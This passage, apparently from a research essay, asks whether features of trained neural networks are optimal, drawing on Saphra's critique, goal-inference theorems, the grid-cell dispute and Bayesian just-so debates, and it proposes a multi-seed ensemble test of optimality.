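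The result is strong evidence against the idea that selective neurons are necessary. It is weaker evidence that they are harmful, because an intervention during training can also improve the network by regularizing it. A researcher could check for this by suppressing some unrelated property equally strongly. If performance improves by the same amount, the selective neurons were probably not the problem.

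### Effects of learning order

Features that a network learns early can also look more important than they are. Suppose a network contains two copies of the two-weight network, each trained without weight decay to reproduce its own input. The first copy starts with uneven weights, (2, 0), and reaches a slope of 0.9 about ten times sooner than the second, which starts at (0.01, 0.01).

Both copies end up reproducing their inputs perfectly. But the first weight ends at 2.06 in the first copy and 1 in the second, so the signal between the two weights has a variance of about 4.2 in the first copy and 1 in the second. A researcher who ranked features by their share of the internal activity would rate the first input about four times as important as the second. Swapping the two copies' starting weights would reverse the ranking without changing the task.

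Early learning can also affect performance in larger networks. Saphra found that starting with an easy task harms these networks, because they learn a simple solution first and may then memorize the exceptions to it. As a student, she trained networks on social media posts, which are informal and varied, and starting with more regular text, such as newspaper articles, was a natural approach. A researcher who suspects that an easy early task has done harm can reorder the training data without changing its content.

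### Saphra's critique and a reply

Saphra had made a general argument for studying training two years earlier, in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She uses the title phrase for methods that examine only the finished network and ignore how it developed. Her example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once believed that the host bird was honoured to have a guest, and only an evolutionary account made it easy to see that the cuckoo was exploiting it. Like Gould and Lewontin, Saphra objects to plausible stories about what a feature is for.

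She lists several other reasons a feature might exist. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been a prerequisite for something that developed later, as sensitivity to light was for the eye. It may have lost out to a competing feature, or be a side effect of training that never had a function. She therefore recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

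One of her own projects shows why this helps. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalized differently. The researchers suspected that training had trapped the networks in separate basins, but one cluster could have consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of either cluster became more closely connected to it over time, so training could trap a network, though some other networks moved to the better cluster.

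The best reply to Saphra is that what a feature does is a separate question from how it arose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of neural networks. Their definition allows explanations that omit training, though they were not responding to Saphra. If someone claims that a neuron makes a language model produce French, other researchers can test the claim by changing the neuron's activity, regardless of how the neuron arose. Checkpoints alone cannot establish such a claim, because they show what happened without showing what caused it.

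Saphra accepts much of this. She writes in her essay that causal claims require interventions and that people knew hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. But she still objects that interventions on a finished network can mislead. Switching off a neuron that interacts strongly with the rest of the network may damage the network's French for reasons unrelated to what the neuron normally does. This is a good reason to be careful with interventions, but better-designed ones could address the problem as well as a study of training could.

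The reply is convincing for claims about how a network works. It does not help a researcher explain a mismatch, which requires knowing whether a feature arose because it lowers the loss. Intervening only on the finished weights could not have distinguished the three two-weight networks with a slope of 0.9.

Checkpoints have to be combined with experiments here too. Saphra mentions a language model that developed an internal structure just before it improved rapidly at difficult grammar. This timing is consistent with the structure making the improvement possible, but an earlier change could also have caused both. Preventing the structure from forming would distinguish the two explanations.

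Saphra notes that companies rarely release checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer, so outside researchers can seldom use either to study the largest models. The Pythia models are an exception. Their checkpoints are public, so Heap and colleagues could compare the trained models with the same models at initialization.

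## Comparing the explanations and revising the model

After these checks, more than one explanation may still fit the network, and a researcher can always invent another, because whatever a network computes minimizes some loss. For instance, a network with a slope of 0.9 is a perfect solution to the task of multiplying by 0.9. It would also be optimal for the original objective under a constraint that rules out every slope above 0.9. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

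### Any behaviour fits any objective

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this for observers who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They describe the agent with three functions. The policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. The observer knows π and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

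Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π does so, which proves the theorem.

Suppose a woman can have cake or fruit every day and always takes the cake. At least three explanations fit:

- She prefers cake and chooses what she prefers.
- She prefers fruit and always chooses the worse option.
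- She has no preference and takes the cake out of habit.

Watching her for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in the earlier complexity penalty. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. All three explanations of the cake come close to this limit, since each adds only a short instruction to the policy. For a real person, however, the first explanation would mean that she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to include her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, so it is longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length,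 so we cannot even use simplicity to tell her goals from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer, and program lengths also depend on the programming language. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals and mistakes are plausible, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

### What the training code settles

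For a trained network, the loss corresponds to the reward function and the training procedure to the planner. A researcher with the code can read both, and can also change the loss and retrain to see what the same planner does with a different reward. If the slope moves from 0.9 to 1.9 when the target moves from 1 to 2, the result of training depends on the target, and this single run rules out the planner used in the proof. Reversing the signs of both the loss and the planner makes no difference here, because maximizing the negative of the loss is the same computation as minimizing the loss.

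Some ambiguity remains because not every preference that the learning rule adds to the written loss is visible in the code. A researcher can count such a preference, like the one for large volumes, as part of the objective or as a departure from it. The choice matters only if the two descriptions predict different results in some experiment, as a penalty and a cap do when the target changes.

The code also does not reveal what goal, if any, a trained network pursues. An observer who has only the network's behaviour faces the same problem as when inferring a person's goal, but researchers can also look inside the network.

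### From random to optimal

A researcher who knows the objective can still ask how strongly it shaped the result. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat this as a matter of degree. If θ stands for a system's parameters and U(θ) for their utility, they set the probability of finding those parameters to

P(θ) = exp(βU(θ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a network, U is the negative of the loss. When β is zero, every setting of the parameters is equally likely, so the objective has no influence. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best solutions. For any given average utility, this is the most random distribution possible, so it assumes as little as it can about everything else.

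Młynarski and colleagues tried the method on 250 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques. The proposed objective was sparsity, meaning that a neuron should respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. They generated a million random filters as the β = 0 case and counted a neuron as optimized if it was sparser than 95% of them. 204 neurons passed, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is the random average and 1 is the best possible, the neurons as a group scored 0.69.

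Scores varied widely around this average. The best-fitting mixture had 135 neurons scoring 0.94, 95 scoring 0.52, and 20 scoring about zero. The low-scoring neurons may be subject to other constraints or serve another objective. They may also contribute to a population that is optimal as a whole, a possibility the analysis did not test.

The same method can compare objectives. For 117 cells in the rat retina, Młynarski and colleagues found a strong fit to predictive coding, in which a cell signals how far the light differs from what the light's recent history predicts. When they assumed that the cells signal the current light level, the best β was negative, so the cells were worse at signaling that level than random cells.

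Almost any trained network would beat random weights, so the more useful comparison is among the solutions that training actually reaches.

### Ten seeds and three solutions

In this invented example, training can reach three types of solution, A, B and C, with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Out of ten seeds, six reach A, three reach B and one reaches C. If the types take up equal volumes of weight space, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−β × loss). The table gives the expected number of seeds reaching each type for three values of β, along with the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results). A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

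| β | A (loss 0) | B (loss 0.1) | C (loss 0.3) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −10.99 |
| 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 | −8.99 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.02 | −13.29 |

The ten seeds have an average loss of 0.06, compared with 0.133 for a random choice among the three types, so they are 55% of the way from random to optimal. If the loss had no influence (β = 0), ten seeds would have an average loss this low only about 3.7% of the time. The best fit is β ≈ 6.1, which makes the results about seven times as probable as β = 0 does.

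This depends entirely on the assumption of equal volumes. If the volumes of A, B and C are in the ratio 6:3:1, a random choice among solutions predicts the observed counts exactly. The log-likelihood is then −8.98 with β = 0, so the loss isn't needed to explain the counts. But if the ratio is 1:3:6, the best β is about 13, and the evidence for optimization is much stronger than with equal volumes.

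For every β, some set of volumes fits the counts perfectly. With β = 10, the volumes would have to be in the ratio of about 6:8.2:20.1. The counts cannot determine both β and the volumes, just as behaviour cannot determine both a planner and a reward, so the researcher has to measure the volumes separately.

These volumes are difficult to estimate in a real network. Random sampling rarely finds any solution, so the researcher might instead estimate each volume from how much noise the solution tolerates. Small errors in measuring that tolerance can produce large errors in the estimated volume. If one region is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times as large. The baseline also depends on how the parameters are described, since choosing a and b at random in the two-weight network gives a different distribution of slopes from choosing ab at random.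 Gradient descent also need not follow the exponential formula, because it starts from particular weights instead of sampling all of them. The researcher should therefore treat β as a summary of the results, not as a setting of the training process.

### Paying for extra assumptions

Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing models of similar complexity. When that isn't possible, a researcher can instead penalize a model for each extra assumption. A standard way to do this is the Akaike information criterion, which amounts to subtracting 1 from the model's log-likelihood for each parameter the researcher fitted to the data.

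| Explanation of the ten seeds | Quantities fitted | Log-likelihood | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization, equal volumes | 0 | −10.99 | −10.99 |
| Optimization, equal volumes | 1 (β) | −8.99 | −9.99 |
| No optimization, volumes chosen to fit | 2 (two volume ratios) | −8.98 | −10.98 |
| No optimization, volumes measured beforehand as 6:3:1 | 0 | −8.98 | −8.98 |

The penalty cancels the advantage of volumes chosen to fit the counts, but not that of volumes measured beforehand. The differences are still small. A gap of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so ten seeds would not be enough to decide between the explanations.

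A researcher can also add assumptions without noticing, by adjusting a constraint until the prediction looks right. Młynarski and colleagues warn that this can amount to overfitting, and that a more flexible utility function makes optimality easier to claim. Even one constraint can change the result. Their retinal cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding when the researchers fitted a separate timescale to each cell and treated it as a constraint, but 0.74 when they compared the cells with the best filter of any timescale.

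A penalty discourages unnecessary assumptions, but an assumption that incurs only a small penalty can still be false. The revised model therefore has to predict something that the researcher did not use to revise it. In the ten-seed example, the researcher could change the task so that type B has a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If β is 6.1 and the volumes are equal, B's share should fall from 32% to 20%. If the volumes are 6:3:1 and the loss has no influence, B's share should stay at 30%. Telling 20% from 30% reliably would take about 150 seeds, and the researcher would also have to check that the new task had not changed the volumes.

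### Grid cells in networks that track position

A dispute over grid cells shows how these problems arise in practice. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice of locations. They form modules whose cells share a lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing differs by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Much evidence links grid cells to path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements.

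Several research groups had reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units, which suggested that grid cells are the natural solution to this task. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this claim by training more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. The test was lenient, because a network counted as grid-like if even one unit passed the threshold, and the search focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

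Whether the networks developed grids depended on the form of their output. Grids did not develop in networks trained to output their position as coordinates, or in networks trained to reproduce Gaussian bumps, in which each output unit is most active at one location and less active further away. They did develop when the output was a "difference of softmaxes", which surrounds each bump with a ring of inhibition. Earlier researchers had compared these outputs to place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring.

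A simplified calculation shows why the ring matters. Suppose each output is a bell curve of width σ minus another that is twice as wide and has the same total weight. A wave of frequency k is present in this shape with strength

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

The strength is zero for a constant pattern, where k = 0, and greatest for a wavelength of about 6.5σ, which is about 78 centimetres when σ = 12 centimetres. Without the wider curve, the constant pattern is strongest and no spacing stands out. The training targets therefore already contain a preferred spacing, which the researcher sets by choosing σ. In the experiments, the grid spacing did increase with σ, and almost every network had only one module.

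Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the size of the outputs' bumps and gave each output several of them, as in real place cells. The networks tracked their position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared. Since so many networks solved the task without grids, path integration alone does not make grid cells optimal.

### The reply and the response to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agreed with the theory they had published in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). In their view, hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. According to this theory, training amplifies the strongest spatial pattern in the targets, and preventing negative activity favours hexagons over squares.

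In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that this theory is about the targets, not path integration. They pointed out that Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grids from simple networks that received no information about movement. Grids appear even without path integration but disappear when the targets change, which is good evidence that the targets cause them.

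The theory's predictions had mixed success. As predicted, networks did not develop grids when their targets lacked a suitable preferred spacing. But most networks whose targets had one did not develop grids either, and a setting that produced grids with one seed failed to do so with two others. In these experiments, a suitable spacing was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained their networks for 20 times as long as the originals, so they had some reason to rule out insufficient training as the cause of the missing grids.

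Part of the dispute depends on the range of bump widths each side tested, and both sides' findings can be true. Sorscher and colleagues reported that grids were robust for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids were highly sensitive to it, even after quadrupling the number of units to match the other side's networks.

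The two sides also disagreed about Gaussian bumps. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices from them, using a more complex network and a high rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked its position well.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why some targets produce grids, and critics of the broader claim that path integration produces grid cells accept much of that explanation. The theory is less successful at repairing that claim, because it needs an additional assumption about the targets, and the available evidence on place cells counts against that assumption.

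### A different objective for grid cells

In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the models proposed since. They do not consider sensitivity to parameters fatal, because the brain might use the parameters that work. They are more concerned about the inhibitory rings and the missing modules. They also note that without path integration, these models tend to produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which experimenters do not observe in animals.

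In their preferred explanation, the code must support path integration, represent position precisely in a form that a nonlinear decoder can read, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. A one-dimensional example shows the advantage of modules. If one module has 9 cells and another has 10, and each module's firing pattern repeats along a track, these 19 cells can distinguish 90 positions, because every position activates a different pair. Distinguishing the same positions with place cells that each fire at a single location would take 90 cells. After one step forward, each module only has to activate its next cell, wherever the animal is on the track. Cells that fired at arbitrary sets of locations could also represent many positions, but the network would have to learn separately how to update each combination.

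The evidence for this combination comes largely from models that omit some of its requirements. Some models that reward only an efficient code for position produce place cells, and others produce grids without the aligned modules seen in animals. Adding path integration aligns the grids, but most of these models still have a single module. Several modules appear only when the model also rewards nonlinear decoding. Each requirement therefore accounts for a specific part of the result, which makes the revision more credible than one that changes the targets until grids appear.

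The objective does not yet explain some cells in the entorhinal cortex that respond to both a grid of locations and the direction the animal is facing. Researchers also knew about modules and their alignment before they built these models, so reproducing them is not a new prediction. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete use as their standard an older family of models, built by hand from connections between neurons. Those models predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same in different environments and behavioural states, and experimenters later confirmed this.

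A reviewer's comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* distinguishes two uses of such a model. If the biological constraints are given, a model that produces grid cells supports the proposed function. If experiments have already established the function, the model can help identify the constraints. According to the reviewer, critics have faulted the models of Sorscher and others for attempting both at once, which is risky because an error in the constraints can hide an error in the function. Experiments on animals reduce that risk. Dorrell and Whittington describe one in which researchers removed a type of receptor from a region that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration. Given this independent evidence for the function, if a model of path integration fails to produce grid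 cells, researchers have reason to re-examine its constraints and other requirements before questioning the function.

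## What interpretability researchers do when a prediction fails

Interpretability researchers mostly use optimality models heuristically. When a trained network differs from the derived optimum, they usually still assume that training found something close to the best available solution, and look for a mistake in the objective, the constraints or the derivation. Others conclude that training fell short or that a feature has a non-adaptive cause, but only for one task at a time. None of the studies discussed so far tests the general thesis that the features of trained networks are mostly optimal.

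### Eleven studies and four questions

Four questions help to tell the two uses apart:

- Did the researchers consider a rival to optimality, such as initialization, a by-product or incomplete training?
- Did they compare numbers or only patterns, and did they check each network?
- How did they respond to the mismatch?
- Did they test that response on anything besides the original mismatch?

The table applies them to eleven studies. A rival counts only if it plays a part in a paper's main argument.

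| Study | Rival to optimality | Check of the fit | Response to the mismatch | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piotrowski and colleagues, belief geometry | No | Shapes and attention weights, one network per setting | Added a constraint | Yes, with a second attention head |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, in-context learning | Discussed, not tested | Numbers, across training conditions | Added a complexity penalty to the objective | Partly, through the timing of the switch |
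| Chanin and colleagues, feature absorption | Partly, through a control with independent features | Losses in a toy case, cases in language models | Corrected the derived optimum | Yes, in language-model autoencoders |
| Compressed computation | No | Loss against a simple solution | Corrected the objective | Yes, by retraining on the corrected target |
| O'Neill and colleagues, one-pass encoders | Poor training, for one result | Correlation with the true codes | Added a constraint | Yes on synthetic data, unclear for GPT-2 |
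| Súkeník and colleagues, neural collapse | No | Losses and ranks in ten runs | Corrected the derived optimum | Yes, in image classifiers |
| Garrod and Keating, neural collapse | Yes, the number of weight settings | Heuristic comparison of dimensions | Proposed a non-adaptive cause | Not separated from initialization |
| Courtois and colleagues, filling shapes | Yes, failed training | Error on longer rows | Concluded that training fell short | Yes, by starting near the optimum |
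| Boursier and Flammarion, noisy regression | Yes, early training | Training and test loss | Concluded that training fell short | Partly, with a smaller learning rate |
| Lecomte and colleagues, shared neurons | Yes, chance collisions | Number of shared neurons at each width | Proposed a non-adaptive cause | Partly, with noise instead of a penalty |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, grid cells | Yes, the choice of targets | Each of more than 11,000 networks | Rejected the claim | Yes, by changing the targets |

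In the first six studies, the researchers changed the optimality model but kept assuming that the network was optimal. Two of the papers are explicit about this. Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to explain "why a model learns these disparate strategies in the first place", and recommend viewing learning as "a rational adaptation to data properties and computational constraints". Piotrowski and colleagues describe their method as "modifying the equations for optimal future token predictions" to fit the limits of attention. Both groups assume that the network solves some constrained problem well, and try to identify that problem.

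Piotrowski and colleagues also write that the geometry inside a transformer "is not an accident". Training with more seeds would test this causal claim. If the decay of the attention weights comes from the task and the architecture, twenty seeds at the same setting should all give a factor close to 0.55, whereas a decay left over from initialization should vary between seeds.

All six groups tested their revision in some way, which is more than Gould and Lewontin's critique would lead one to expect. But none of the six papers tests a non-adaptive model against the revised one on the same measurements. Biologists, too, still publish claims of local optimality without specifying a single alternative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

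The five studies that reached other conclusions come mostly from learning theory and neuroscience, where researchers often ask whether training reaches a given solution. Lecomte and colleagues' work on shared neurons is the main exception. One possible reason for this difference between fields is that revising a constraint gives interpretability researchers a new mechanism to look for inside the network, whereas concluding that training fell short tells them little about what the network does instead.

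Biologists rarely test the general thesis either. According to *Optimality Explanations* (Rice, 2012), few if any evolutionary biologists use optimality models to test adaptationism, and that use could only be temporary, because nobody would need the models for it once the question was settled.

In one of Rice's examples, Parker calculated that a male dung fly should mate for 41 minutes to fertilize the most eggs per hour, allowing for the time he spends guarding the female and finding another. The flies averaged 36 minutes. A biologist using the model as a heuristic would take the five-minute gap as a sign that the model has the main trade-off right but is missing some smaller factor. To use the same result as a test, the biologist must first say how large a gap would count as failure. Rice also warns that even a perfect match would not be enough to explain the behaviour, because a model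 with false assumptions can make correct predictions.

### Selected tasks and unpublished failures

The table covers only eleven well-known or instructive mismatches, so it cannot show how often trained networks are optimal or how researchers usually respond when they are not. It excludes studies in which the network matched the optimum at the first attempt. Several of the studies also use small networks built for one experiment, and researchers might respond differently with large models that are too expensive to retrain.

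The choice of tasks adds another bias. Piotrowski and colleagues chose the Mess3 process partly because its optimal predictor is tractable and its geometry is easy to visualize. Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings that were already popular in research on in-context learning. These choices are sensible for a heuristic study, but networks may behave differently on tasks whose optimum nobody can derive.

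*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises a similar complaint about psychology. It identifies two related problems. Researchers can report only the tasks on which people look optimal (task selection), and for each task they can choose the version of the model that makes people look optimal (model selection).

Failed predictions may also go unpublished. Suppose researchers make 100 optimality predictions and half of them fail. They publish 45 of the 50 successes. Of the 50 failures, they publish 15 as failures, drop 15, and report the other 20 as successes after adjusting a constraint. Readers would see 65 successes in 80 papers, or 81%, although only 50% of the original predictions succeeded.

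The bias could also favor failed predictions, because a surprising failure attracts attention. The grid-cell networks and the compressed computation model became interesting when a popular claim about each failed. Without a record of predictions made before training, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

### Rational analysis and the charge of just-so stories

Cognitive scientists had this argument before interpretability researchers did. Around 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, the method that Wurgaft and colleagues adopt. It has six steps:

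1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Describe the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the goals, environment and limits.
5. Compare this prediction with what people do.
6. If the prediction fails, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The last step makes this a heuristic use of optimality. Like Maynard Smith's method in biology, it has no rule for when to stop revising and conclude that people are not optimal.

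Many later models in this tradition are Bayesian, meaning they assume that people combine prior beliefs with new evidence as probability theory prescribes. In 2012, Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers could adjust these models to make almost any behaviour look optimal. If the data had come out differently, they wrote, researchers would have built a different Bayesian theory to reach the same conclusion.

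A medical example from their paper shows how much freedom the prior gives. A blood test detects 99.5% of lung cancers and gives a false alarm for 1% of people without the disease. If 0.5% of 30-year-old men have lung cancer, one who tests positive has a 33% chance of having it. For a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior probability of one in three, the same result means a 98% chance.

An estimate of 70% for the younger man's chance is correct for someone who believes that 2.3% of such men have lung cancer, even though it looks like an error. Every answer between 0 and 100% is optimal for some prior, so a researcher who chooses the prior after hearing the answer can always find one that makes the answer optimal. The same objection applies to the exponent and the file size that Wurgaft and colleagues adjusted, although three fitted numbers leave much less freedom when they have to account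 for many training conditions at once.

Bowers and Davis also objected that researchers seldom compared Bayesian models with simpler theories in which people rely on rules of thumb that are good enough. Both kinds of theory imply that people do reasonably well, so they often predict nearly the same behaviour, and data that fit one may fit the other equally well. The same problem arises with networks, because any account of successful training will predict outputs close to the optimum.

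The other charge was that rational analysis starts from the task and neglects what goes on inside the head. This applies less to interpretability, where researchers can read the architecture and measure the internal activity. Piotrowski and colleagues took their constraint from how attention works and then checked it against the trained weights.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bayesian modellers compare behaviour with an optimal solution to explain the behaviour, and rarely to show that people are optimal. If the two match, people may behave that way because it solves the problem well. Griffiths and colleagues agree that researchers who do claim optimality need strong limits on their assumptions. One study of everyday predictions met this standard by measuring the real distributions of the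 quantities involved and using them as the priors, which left nothing to adjust.

One reply to the charge that Bayesian models cannot fail is to distinguish a model from a framework. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and experiments can refute it. A framework, such as Bayesian modelling, is a set of tools for building models. No single experiment can refute it, so scientists judge it by whether its models keep making new predictions that succeed or constantly need revising to fit the data.

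Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. For example, people recognize common words faster, and the effect roughly follows the logarithm of a word's frequency. Some neural-network models of reading had the logarithm built in because it fits the data, while a Bayesian model derives the effect by using each word's frequency as its prior probability. They concluded that other models contain as many arbitrary choices, but that those choices are harder to see.

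Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that the explanation often seems to be only that people perform nearly optimally. If so, modellers cannot say they are not interested in optimality, because their explanations depend on it.

The distinction between models and frameworks is useful for interpretability, but it leaves some criticisms unanswered. By the standard of Griffiths and colleagues, the constrained belief update has been productive, because it predicted where a second attention head would matter. The complexity penalty has been productive where it predicted later switches, but it had to be adjusted where Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied a file size by five. A productive framework can still rest on a false assumption, so even many such successes would not show that trained networks are usually optimal without a count of the failures.

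### An ensemble test for networks

Orzack and Sober proposed such a count for biology in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. They suggested organizing it as an "Adaptationism Project", by analogy with the Human Genome Project, and thought biologists might complete it in about ten years. Zhang (2022) notes in *Empirical adaptationism revisited* that nobody had carried it out after 28 years.

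A version for neural networks would need five things:

- **Tasks sampled by rule.** Researchers could draw the probabilities of many hidden Markov processes at random, instead of choosing one with an attractive geometry. Bayes' rule gives the best predictor for every such process.
- **Predictions and tolerances fixed in advance.** In a volume that Orzack and Sober edited in 2001, the summary of a study of 15 fig-wasp species reports "often quantitative agreement" with the optimum, whereas Millstein read the same study as showing that the numbers seldom fit.
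- **Many seeds for each task.** If a fifth of seeds end in a worse solution, three seeds will miss it 51% of the time, but twenty will miss it only about 1% of the time.
- **Rival models.** For each task, researchers would also derive what an untrained network, an early stop or a preference for large volumes would produce, and give these models the same chance to fit.
- **A count of every failure.** The count would include runs that never converge. If researchers repaired a model after it failed, the repaired model would have to pass on newly drawn tasks.

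This would take much less work with networks than with organisms. Fifty tasks with twenty seeds each come to 1,000 runs. Repeating each run three times, once with longer training, once without weight decay and once starting from the derived optimum, brings the total to 4,000. That is well below the number of networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained to study grid cells alone. A biologist who wants comparable data has to follow individual animals for much of their lives and cannot start any of them at the optimum.

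Some of the data may already exist. Orzack and Sober suspected that many biologists had measured individuals repeatedly without analysing how they differed. Researchers who trained networks from several seeds and published only the average could likewise report each network separately.

Researchers who study networks also avoid most of a problem that Zhang raises about time. A biologist studying a new ability in laboratory bacteria may need to explain less than two decades of evolution, while the coelacanth's deep-sea vision took up to 200 million years to evolve. Zhang doubts that each should count as one success. Every training run has a recorded first step, but researchers would still need a common rule for choosing the last one. A network that generalizes after 10,000 steps and memorizes after 40,000 could pass or fail depending on when they stopped training it.

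Researchers would also have to decide which alternatives the trained solution has to beat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith that adaptationism can be true at a fine grain and false at a coarse one. Most populations may sit near the nearest fitness peak even though constraints explain why large regions of possible forms remain empty. Similarly, if a solution only has to beat its immediate neighbours in weight space, most runs that settle in a minimum will pass. A wide network that settles on neural collapse can pass this test even if it does not beat the low-rank solution.

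### What counts as one feature

The hardest part would be defining the population of features. Zhang compares sampling traits with drawing beads from a box to estimate how many are red. The bead estimate works because each bead is a separate object with the same chance of being drawn. But biologists disagree about where one trait ends and the next begins, and they cannot sample a trait that nobody has identified.

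Network features have the same problem. Shi and colleagues note that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several latents. Suppose nine of a network's ten features are optimal, or 90%. If an autoencoder splits the tenth into eleven latents and represents each of the others with one, a researcher who counts latents will find nine optimal ones out of twenty, or 45%.

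Orzack and Sober faced a small version of this problem when they counted three sex-ratio behaviours of *Nasonia* wasps as one trait because at least some of them were correlated. They recommended the same caution in general, but admitted they did not know how to count two correlated traits if only one was optimal. Researchers could group latents that tend to be active together, but the result would depend on how strong a correlation they required, and grouping would not fix absorption.

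Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by counting tasks instead of features. For each sampled task, they would compare the loss and one internal measurement, specified in advance, with the derived optimum. The result would apply to small networks on tasks with a known best solution. It would not settle whether most features in a large language model exist because they lower the loss.

The answer to that question could depend on how researchers search. Zhang points out that the more effort biologists put into studying apparent design, the more cases of optimality they are likely to find, so a tally of published traits would partly reflect what they chose to study. A catalogue of features from sparse autoencoders would have a similar bias, because the sparsity penalty influences which features researchers find.
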